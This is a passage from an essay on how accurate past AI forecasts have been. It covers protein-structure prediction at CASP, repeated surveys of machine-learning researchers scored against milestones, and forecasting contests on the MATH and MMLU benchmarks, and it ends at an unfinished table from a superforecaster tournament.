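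For the starting point, automatic-ally gives the average GDT_TS as 40 in 2016 and about 58 in 2018. CASP's overviews instead track the score of the best model that any group submitted for each target. On the hardest targets, Lupas and colleagues put this score at around 40 before the 2018 round and over 60 in that round, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues put it at about 85 in 2020. The two series are broadly consistent up to 2018, but neither confirms the other's exact figures.

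| Score on the hardest targets | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 if the last step repeats | 2020 in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the leading group | 40 | about 58 | about 76 | about 87 (median) |
| Best model from any group | about 40 | over 60 | over 80 | about 85 |

In the first row, AlphaFold 2 beat the extrapolation by about 11 points, which is a little over a year of progress at 9 points a year. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the row compares an average with a median, and very low scores pull an average down more than a median. Two of the hardest targets had such scores, apparently in part because the proteins or the experimental data were unusual.

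In the second row, the surprise is less than 5 points, or about six months. But this series understates DeepMind's advance. In 2018 the series combined the best models from all the groups, and AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of targets. In 2020 another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets, so nearly all of the 2020 result came from one program.

Someone who assumed the last gain would repeat would therefore have done rather well. The blogger Automatic-ally, who made no claim to expertise, noticed in December 2018 that about two more gains of that size would take the score close to 100. Two more gains of 18 points would have brought it to 94 in 2022. Automatic-ally also passed on AlQuraishi's warning that these gains might need revolutionary ideas.

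It was not obvious, however, that a forecaster should have expected the latest gain to repeat. If 18 points was 1.8 times the recent average, that average was 10 points a round. Adding 10 points every two years would have given 68 in 2020, and the score would not have reached 87 until late 2024. Anyone who included the flat decade before 2012 would have chosen a later date still. AlQuraishi's figure of 85 for 2022 falls between the results of repeating the latest gain and using the recent average. Averaging the two earlier gains with AlphaFold's gives a similar result, with about 13 points a round and a score of about 83 in 2022.

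Some evidence supported the steeper line. AlQuraishi also noted that the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's, though it had made few headlines. Almost all of the 20 points gained between 2012 and 2016 must therefore have come after 2014, so by 2018 the field had made two large gains in a row. But two gains are not much to base a trend on, especially when the difficulty of the targets varies from one contest to the next.

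The gain on the hardest targets grew from 18 points to nearly 30. No extrapolation suggested that the pace would increase so close to the top. A score with a maximum of 100 can't keep rising by 18 points a round, and AlQuraishi had good reason to think the fine details would be harder than the overall shape.

AlQuraishi's two forecasts were wrong by different amounts. AlphaFold 2 reached the milestone in his published forecast, a score of about 85 on the hardest targets, two years early. The milestone in his unpublished forecast, scores above 90 on most targets, came perhaps eight years early if it refers to all targets, since about two-thirds of them passed 90 in 2020. Only about 30% of the hardest targets did. When people on Twitter credited him with predicting the breakthrough, he replied that he "most certainly had not".

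His forecast was wrong about DeepMind but fit the other groups. He judged that the next best group in 2020 was roughly on course for the accuracy he had expected in 2022. He had also suggested in 2018 that, without DeepMind, academics might have matched AlphaFold's gain by 2020 by combining the strengths of two rival programs. In 2020 automatic servers, none of them DeepMind's, did about as well as the best models of 2018. This suggests that he understood his own field well, though it isn't a clean test, because academics had by then learned from the first AlphaFold.

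### What forecasters could see

Several signs that the problem might soon give way were public by the end of 2018:

- The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of experimental structures, gave programs a great many worked examples. Researchers had added 2,938 structures in 2000 and were adding several times as many a year by 2018.
- CASP gave every team the same blind test, and a score that made it cheap to tell a good answer from a bad one.
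- Deep learning had improved the results in two successive contests. The assessors of the hard targets, in *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), reported that at least one model had roughly the right overall shape for every target, which was probably unprecedented.
- DeepMind had money, computing power and experts in machine learning, and had won at its first attempt.

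These were good reasons to expect rapid progress, but most of them didn't indicate when it would come. The archive and the blind test, for example, had also existed throughout the years when progress was flat.

Nobody outside DeepMind could see the new design, though some of its ingredients were public. AlQuraishi had built one of the first programs that learned to predict a protein's structure directly from its sequence. But it had done poorly in 2018, partly because it made little use of the evolutionary evidence that helped competing programs, so observers had little reason to expect that approach to succeed. Labs also kept their work secret before each contest, so the field learned of its progress only every two years.

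The choice of measure also mattered. The best precision in the contact-prediction category was 74.4% in 2018 and 75.1% in 2020, so a forecaster who followed this intermediate step instead of the finished structures would have seen almost no progress in the two years that produced AlphaFold 2. The best programs came to depend less on having many related sequences, but the top precision scores did not reflect that improvement.

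### Scientific problems and engineering problems

AlQuraishi explains his error by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, competent specialists know what pieces they need, though the work may be enormous. In a scientific problem, nobody knows the path to a solution, so finding one may take a year, a decade or a century, even if the path turns out to be short. He thinks predicting protein structure was a scientific problem until AlphaFold 2, and that it proved easier in some ways than specialists had expected.

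This explains well why he couldn't know the date, and it resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge. It doesn't fully explain why he guessed too late. A forecaster who doesn't know the path should give a wide range of dates, with some chance of an early solution as well as a late one. AlQuraishi had said in 2018 that further progress would probably need new ideas. He seems to have treated this mainly as a reason for delay, although new ideas could also bring the date forward.

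It is also not always clear in advance whether a problem is scientific or one of engineering. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering. He also thought DeepMind would probably not have found the ideas without the people and computers to try many alternatives quickly. If so, money can also help solve a scientific problem sooner, by paying for a faster search for ideas.

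He used the distinction to make new predictions, which is a better test of it. In 2020 he classed predicting the structures of complexes, in which several proteins fit together, as an engineering problem, and expected it to be easier than predicting the structures of single proteins had been before AlphaFold 2. He considered how a protein moves from a loose chain to its final shape to be still a scientific problem, which might take five years or a hundred to solve.

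The prediction about complexes has held up fairly well. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) records a large increase in the accuracy of modeled complexes by 2022, mostly from AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. But CASP still calls complexes between antibodies and their targets a major failure of deep learning. AlQuraishi had acknowledged that some of the remaining engineering might take more work than the original breakthrough. The distinction may help a forecaster judge whether a problem will be solved, but it helps little in judging when.

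### What the prediction platforms said

Probabilities that prediction platforms gave for the 2020 result before it happened are hard to find. Metaculus, a site where volunteers post probabilities, has a question on whether there will be a breakthrough in protein-structure prediction before 2031. Its forecasters now put this at 99%, but that figure dates from after the event, so it isn't evidence that they predicted the result.

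A later Metaculus question gives a cleaner test, though of a different skill. *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) opened in December 2021 and concerned the 2022 contest. Alphabet is DeepMind's parent company. The 127 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but DeepMind did not enter and the question resolved No.

The forecasters may have been right that DeepMind had the strongest team. But DeepMind could win only if it entered, so its chance of winning could not be higher than its chance of entering. A 90% forecast of a win therefore allowed at most a 10% chance that the company would stay out, for example because it decided it had nothing more to prove.

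An essay on Metaculus, written before the contest, treats whether Alphabet would enter and whether it would win as separate questions. The author gave a 50% chance that Alphabet would enter, reasoning that DeepMind had already had the publicity and might prefer to show off something more practical, such as drug discovery. If Alphabet did enter, the author expected it to win some kind of overall ranking. The overall estimate was 40%, which implies about an 80% chance of winning after entering. The essay's Brier score is 0.16, much better than the crowd's 0.81.

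As this question shows, a forecast about an AI system's ability can fail because of a decision by the company that owns it. A single question is too little evidence to conclude that the essay's author is the better forecaster.

### After the breakthrough

AlphaFold 2 solved only part of what people call protein folding. It needed databases of related sequences, and it predicted one fixed shape for a single chain. Real proteins move, change shape when they bind to other molecules, and often work in groups.

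Some of this work has advanced quickly. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, the year AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with an outside academic. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that DeepMind restricted access to the new model and that drug companies have helped pay for OpenFold, an open alternative that AlQuraishi co-founded. A collaboration that includes DeepMind has added almost two million confident predictions of protein complexes to the public AlphaFold database, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. The research organization Biohub (2026) has released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures.

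After the jumps of 2020 and 2022, accuracy at CASP showed signs of a plateau in 2024. Anyone who had extended the trend of the previous few contests would this time have forecast too much progress. Deep-learning methods that year were usually no better than older ones for RNA and DNA, and both failed badly when no related structure was available. Predictions of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins often fell short of experimental accuracy. Proteins with few known relatives, very large complexes and proteins with several shapes also remained difficult.

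Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, saw promise in more training data and in programs that combine deep learning with traditional physics-inspired methods. So physics may still be useful for the problems AlphaFold 2 left unsolved, even though AlphaFold 2 had seemed to make it unnecessary.

At the CASP meeting in Rome in late 2026, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs and chooses among their answers, as Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Placing first means only that the team did better than its rivals, and its predicted structures could still be well short of experimental accuracy.

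General-purpose AI systems have begun to work on proteins too. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, and match or beat specialized programs on most of the tasks it tried. Predicting a complete structure was still a clear weakness. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested AI coding agents on predicting structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

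## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

Surveys test expert judgment more fairly than famous predictions do, because the people who run them choose the questions before anyone knows which answers will be wrong. The longest series began in 2016, when Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and beating the best human players at Angry Birds. They have since repeated the survey three times.

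### Four rounds of nearly the same questions

The surveys chose respondents who had published research and did not require a forecasting record. In 2016 and 2022 they invited recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions in those two rounds were identical. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added authors from four more publication venues, who held similar opinions to the NeurIPS and ICML authors.

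AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team invited 19,874 people, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team used to build its list.

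The surveys also include two broad questions: when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of "all tasks" by | 50% chance of "all occupations" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

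Nobody can score the two broad forecasts yet, so the evidence about accuracy comes from the narrow milestones.

Grace and colleagues ask about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. No respondent answers every question. In 2023 each saw four of the narrow tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. Respondents might have to forecast tasks outside their specialty, such as a computer vision researcher estimating when a program will win at poker.

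### The first score: 0.21

In February 2023 an analyst judged which of the 32 milestones from 2016 AI had reached, looking for public evidence that a system had done each task. For the experts' forecasts, he used the answers to the fixed-probabilities version. "Feasible" meant that a rich laboratory could do the task in under a year, so he compared what AI had demonstrated six and a half years after the survey with what the experts thought would be feasible after five and a half.

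The experts' answers implied that about 9 of the 32 milestones should have happened. The analyst counted 10 and thought the true number was probably between 7 and 15. The milestones reached included transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering factual questions and playing poker at championship level.

He then worked out a Brier score. If the experts had put a task at 10% after three years and 50% after ten, he rounded down and used 10%. The result was 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. He also tried shifting all the dates:

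| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every milestone takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every milestone takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every milestone comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

On this evidence, the experts judged the overall speed of progress about right, which is impressive given that large language models appeared during the forecast period.

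The experts were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecaster in 2016 who correctly guessed that about 9 of the 32 would happen, and gave each one the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts, without distinguishing between milestones as different as poker and laundry.

The experts gave eight milestones at least an even chance of happening by the time of the scoring. Four of these happened (50%), compared with six of the other 24 (25%), but luck alone would produce a result at least this good about one time in five. The analyst was more favorable to the experts on this point. He shuffled their dates randomly among the milestones once and got a worse score, 0.31, but that shuffle was also worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27.

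Most of the experts' penalty came from six milestones that happened although the analyst's method gave them only a 10% chance. Three were about answering questions or explaining things. The other three were writing code, transcribing speech, and making a new video of a scene from a different angle. The analyst noticed that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

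### Arguments over what counts

The score also depended on some close calls. The analyst first published a score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers objected.

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a level above 99.8% of human StarCraft II players, and the analyst at first counted the StarCraft milestone as met. He changed his verdict to "not met" because the question was about beating the best players, which AlphaStar had not shown it could do consistently.

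The other was whether AI could explain its choices in computer games. A reader had got ChatGPT to explain its moves in chess, though it eventually began making illegal ones. The analyst tried Scrabble and another game, was just about convinced, and changed this verdict to "met".

Only the second change affected the score. The experts had given the StarCraft milestone a 50% chance, so it added 0.25 to the total whether or not the analyst judged it met. They had given the explanations milestone a 10% chance, so its contribution rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that increase accounts for the whole rise in the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

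High-school history essays were harder to judge. Several readers thought ChatGPT could obviously write good ones. The analyst had looked for a ChatGPT essay with high marks, but found a teacher who gave two of its essays 9 out of 20 or less. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot came out slightly after his deadline. If he had counted the essays as a success, the experts' score would have been 0.24, close to the score for answering 50% to everything but still better than the 0.29 for making all the dates 1.5 times earlier or later.

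The wording of the two sorting milestones was open to interpretation. One required a system that could write code for quicksort, a standard sorting method, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could do this, but it had trained on public programs that included quicksort. A researcher at AI Impacts thought this disqualified Codex. The analyst replied that "given" referred to what a user supplies when asking for the code, not to the system's training data. If he had accepted the objection, the experts' score would have improved to 0.19, because they had thought success by then was unlikely.

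The other sorting milestone required learning to sort lists much longer than those in training. The AI Impacts researcher did not think language models should count for this one either, but the analyst relied on a different kind of learned program, and the researcher accepted his judgment. As with StarCraft, this judgment did not affect the score, because the experts had given the milestone a 50% chance.

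Each of these disputes is about a single milestone, but every milestone that was given a 10% chance and then happened worsens the average score by 0.025. Two or three of them can turn a good score into one no better than a forecaster would get by giving every milestone a 50% chance.

### The same questions in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander judged the 2016 round even more favorably. He compared the experts' median dates with the years when he judged AI had reached each milestone. By his count, the experts had been too optimistic about six and too pessimistic about six. Their median date for high-school essays was 2023, which he judged exactly right. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range they had given, since they had been 90% sure AI would have won by the time he wrote.

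Alexander then checked the 2022 round and found that the experts had done much worse. Nine milestones had already happened, all of them earlier than the new median dates. Eight had happened before the year by which the experts gave them a 10% chance. He describes these eight as falling outside the experts' 90% confidence interval, but the range between the 10% and 90% dates is an 80% interval.

AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median answer for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. AI had reached the milestones for grouping unfamiliar objects and writing quicksort in 2021, but the median answer for both was 2025. Grace and colleagues had kept such items so that the survey would match the 2016 version.

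Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as asking for something harder. Alexander tests this explanation with five milestones that, in his judges' view, AI first reached with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. The same assumption could not have misled respondents about these milestones, yet their median answers were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

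Alexander's count of nine milestones early and none late is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 round was 2024, for Angry Birds, so when he wrote in 2023, any milestone already reached had to count as early and none could yet be late. The five ChatGPT milestones are also closer to one surprise than to five, because a single system reached them all at once.

The eight milestones that came before their 10% dates are still a serious forecasting failure. If the experts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that early, but eight did so within a year of the survey. The experts also predicted the order poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do each task and how soon it did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

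The 2022 respondents were broadly comparable to the 2016 group. They had published at the same conferences, and 17% of those invited replied, compared with 21% in 2016. About 45 people took part in both surveys. It seems unlikely that researchers became much worse at forecasting while their field was making its fastest progress, so Alexander looked for a reason the same habits could produce a good result in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

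### Always about the same distance away

His explanation is that many respondents estimate how many years away a task is without tying the estimate to a calendar date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless might say "about six years" in any year. If AI manages the task in 2023, that forecast was about one year too early if made in 2016 and about five years too late if made in 2022.

Alexander tested this by comparing the median dates from the two rounds, held six years apart. The dates should have stayed the same if respondents had real dates in mind and had learned nothing new, but should all have been six years later in the second round if respondents always predicted the same number of years ahead. The typical milestone's date was three years later, halfway between the two.

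The average shift was only about one year because three dates moved much earlier. The date for proving theorems publishable in top journals moved from 2066 to 2037, the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027, and the date for writing a best-selling novel from 2046 to 2032. Without these three, the tendency for dates to move later is stronger. Grace and colleagues report the same tendency in a smaller set of comparisons, in which 15 of 18 tasks from 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones.

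Forecasters can have good reasons to move a predicted date later. Someone who thinks a task has the same chance of being solved each year should keep predicting the same wait until it is solved. A forecaster may also have learned something discouraging, for instance that household robots had made little progress since 2016. Neither reason would justify forecasting that AI would first win at poker in 2027, when it had already done so in 2019.

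The 2022 respondents also deserve some credit for the large changes in the mathematics forecasts. Their forecast for the Putnam competition was off by only a couple of years, as the 2025 evidence below shows, while the 2016 forecast was off by decades. This makes it hard to argue that the 2016 group just understood AI better.

The forecasts for "all tasks" don't fit the pattern either. In 2016 the experts gave AI a 50% chance of doing all tasks within 45 years, and by the end of 2024 that had fallen to 18 years. Their 50% date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT. Researchers do change their forecasts when something dramatic happens, but in 2022 they didn't foresee how soon that would be.

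### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

A more basic problem is that respondents may not have had a settled view. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor as the point when machines could do the same for any occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, and in both, respondents were told to ignore jobs, such as serving on a jury, where being human is an advantage in itself.

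An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2061, but every occupation only by 2138, according to Alexander, or 2136, according to Grace and colleagues. In the 2024 round, the two dates were still 56 years apart.

No one knows exactly why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ so much. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Perhaps this made them think of obstacles that they wouldn't consider when asked about "every task". Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The questions therefore differ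 in more than wording, though it is hard to see how these other differences could justify a gap of half a century.

Answers also depend on whether a survey asks for the year when an event reaches a given probability or for its probability by a given year. In 2016, respondents asked when "all tasks" would have a 50% chance typically said in 40 years, while those asked for the probability at 40 years typically said 30%. For a hit song, the median date for a 50% chance was ten years away, but the median probability at ten years was 27.5%. If the two halves of the sample had held the same beliefs, that probability should have been 50%.

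In 2023, the 50% date for "all tasks" was 17 years away in one question format and 34 years away in the other. The published date, 2047, combines the two, so it depends partly on the decision to give each format to half the respondents. Asking about fixed years usually produces later dates, but less consistently for the narrow tasks. In a check of ten tasks from 2016, fixed years gave later dates for five, the same dates for three, and earlier dates for two.

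Grace and colleagues tried a third approach, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At the same rate, the typical area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for "all tasks" in the same survey, but far below the 93 they gave for all occupations.

Analysts have to choose how to combine survey answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) separates the choice of what kind of curve to fit to each person's three points from the choice of how to merge the curves into one. The 2016 results show why this matters. In the figures Grace and colleagues published in 2017, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years after the survey, or 2116. The averaged curve, which also includes people who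 answered in the other format, gives 2136.

Some answers are more stable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that the organization's 2023 survey asked about the chance of human extinction or something similar in four ways. Three versions had a median of 5% and the other had 10%. This agreement shows that people answered consistently, but it doesn't show that they were right.

For the narrow milestones, these effects limit what we can learn from an error of a few years. If a different question format would have moved the same group's answer from 2026 to 2030, we can't infer much about whether they understood the technology from a milestone reached in 2028.

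### Ten years on

As of late 2026, the median forecast dates for 28 of the 32 milestones from 2016 have passed. The other four concern the Putnam competition, publishable theorems, a best-selling novel and an unknown human language. This table lists some of the most informative milestones, with dates counted from 2016.

| Milestone | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
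| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | Met by 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | Disputed |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | Met in 2023, though the exact date is disputed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | Probably met; no agreed test |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Disputed |
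| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Not shown; little effort since 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Not shown; no serious attempt by a large laboratory |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Not shown; little effort at this exact standard |
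| Beat the best Go players after about 50,000 practice games | 2019–20 | 2024–25 | 2035–36 | Not shown; little effort |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2018 | 2021–22 | 2026 | Not shown at the required speed |

The clearest large error is the 2016 respondents' forecast for the Putnam competition, which was about 25 years too late. AI reached the milestone well before the date by which they gave it a 10% chance. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90. Those problems were already public, which leaves some room for doubt. The following month the start-up Axiom said its system had solved all twelve problems of the new contest with proofs that a computer could check, though some took longer than the contest allows. Both companies were reporting on their own systems,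 but checkable proofs of new problems are strong evidence.

Theorem-proving is harder to judge because the milestone requires more than proving one important result. The system has to choose theorems as well as prove them, and do so routinely and autonomously. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), an informal survey of junior mathematicians, mentions that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was announced in September 2026. The problem concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases, and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

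If the solution holds up, AI has already proved something that any top journal would want to publish, and the more recent forecasts were also far off. VentureBeat reported that respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to produce publishable theorems and 27 to solve a Millennium Prize problem. A different panel of experts in 2025 disagreed widely about the prize problems. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance of a solution by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

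But an announced proof may not be accepted, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before awarding one. One success also wouldn't show that AI can do this routinely. A strict judge could reasonably consider the milestone from the 2016 survey still open, while a lenient one would say it arrived 40 years before its median date. The 2016 respondents gave it about a 10% chance of happening by 2026, so even on the lenient view it arrived at the early edge of their range.

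Whether AI has reached the Atari and pop music milestones is disputed for other reasons. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual test set. That would be six years earlier than forecast, unless "all Atari games" means every game ever released for the console. AI-made songs have appeared on some American genre charts, including a country chart for paid downloads in 2025, but leading that chart takes far fewer sales than entering the main Top 40. Whether such a song is "good enough" for the Top 40 depends on listeners, and perhaps on publicity, as much as on AI.

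The laundry milestone shows how a short description can leave out important conditions. In Alexander's table, robots fold laundry "as well as the best humans", but the survey question set the standard at the quality and speed of a typical employee in a clothing shop. In 2024, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, showed a robot taking clothes from a dryer and folding them. In 2025, its robots folded unfamiliar clothes in a home they had not trained in, but took much longer over each item than a shop employee would. Without the speed requirement, the milestone would probably count as met, about three years late.

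Among the tasks AI has not yet done, Angry Birds is the one experts were most confident it would have done by now. Players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and the question was about new levels that the program could not practise on. Experts had good reasons to think this would be easy, since the screen is simple and every shot gets a clear score. Small academic teams have worked on it for a yearly competition, but no large laboratory has put in anything like the effort DeepMind put into Go. The lack of a champion program is therefore weak evidence of what such a laboratory could do.

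The analyst who scored the survey in 2023 tried to estimate how much this mattered for four tasks: Angry Birds, laundry, Go with few practice games and Atari with twenty minutes' practice. He thought there was a 40–50% chance that the leading laboratories would have managed two of them if they had tried all four a year earlier. He put little weight on this guess, but nobody has a much better way to answer the question Grace and colleagues asked.

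Scoring the forecasts again in 2026 depends heavily on such guesses. The experts surveyed in 2016 gave nine milestones at least a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, so about eight should be feasible by now if the experts were well calibrated. AI has publicly reached four: grouping objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions and playing poker. Four others have no well-known demonstration that meets the full standard: playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, folding laundry and playing Atari games after twenty minutes of practice. Whether AI has reached the ninth, telephone banking, depends on the bank and the customers.

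Under the 2023 analyst's method, another 19 milestones now have a stated chance of 50%. Each adds the same amount to the total score whether or not it has happened, so the disputes over pop songs and Atari don't affect the result. The last four milestones had chances of about 10% or less. The Putnam competition is a clear success, the theorems are disputed, and the novel and the unknown language are counted here as not yet met.

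If only public demonstrations count, the experts' Brier score is between about 0.28 and 0.33, depending on how the banking and theorem tasks are judged. That is worse than assigning a 50% probability to every task. If StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and the Atari task were all feasible for a laboratory that made a serious effort, the score is between about 0.18 and 0.23, roughly as good as in 2023. The 2016 survey asked about feasibility, so the second range could be the right one. But it counts those four tasks as successes although nobody has publicly demonstrated them, and three of them are games, where the experts had expected AI to do especially well.

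## Have forecasting specialists and prediction platforms done better?

AI researchers know their subject, but few practise forecasting. Superforecasters have an excellent record in forecasting tournaments but are usually not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Since 2021, several groups have asked superforecasters, experts and the crowds on prediction platforms questions about AI with fixed end dates. Enough of these questions have closed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

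### A contest on competition mathematics

In 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, released MATH, a benchmark of math contest problems. The best system that summer solved 6.9% of them. At least one person told the group the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

In August the group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants had to predict the highest score that any system would reach on MATH, and on three other benchmarks, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compares the first year's forecasts with the results:

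| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters had allowed for results like the last two, but they had considered scores like those on MATH and MMLU very unlikely.

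Google's Minerva model set the MATH record, and Google published the result on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high instead of almost 38 points too low. But the timing doesn't explain the whole miss. The forecasters' central forecast for 2025 was just over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, and Minerva reached that level three years early.

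Steinhardt considered whether the entrants had been careless, or whether Hypermind's software was at fault because it limited how wide a range they could enter. He had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They could draw a distribution of any shape. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, which Minerva went on to reach in 2022.

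Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the contest, thought the software's limit on how wide he could make his range might have mattered for MMLU. He gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters could have checked how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. When the contest opened, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so a low score didn't show that the problems would stay hard. On one of these other benchmarks, LAMBADA, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted to having thought of this only afterwards, and one example chosen in hindsight doesn't show how often such jumps happen, but a jump like Minerva's did have a precedent.

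### The second round

Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers, himself included, would have done even worse than the contest's forecasters. In July 2022 he tested this by publishing his own forecasts for June 2023.

Steinhardt did well. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his median forecast was slightly too high. The best MMLU score, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives as 86.4%, was at his 66th percentile, so that median was slightly too low. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judges that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

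Hypermind's forecasters had another month to decide and again missed badly on MMLU, where the result was far outside their final range. Their median in July was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two already published methods should give 74.2%. On MATH, Hypermind's range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result.

Steinhardt had published his reasons, so he could check those too. He had expected the gains on MMLU to come mainly from larger models, and they did. On MATH, he had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that developers usually also train larger models on more data. His success was therefore partly due to understanding, although he was grading himself and on only two questions.

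He offers two explanations for why experts did better than he had expected. Those who agree to publish forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't. People also take more care over a written probability than over a hallway remark, and his impression of what experts thought had come from hallway remarks.

The result on MATH also depended on a rule against calculators. Within weeks of the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%. If the rules had allowed running code, a forecast of around 70% would have looked too low by then.

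### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months and four stages, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about threats to humanity, from pandemics to AI, along with many short-term questions. The rules rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

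By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
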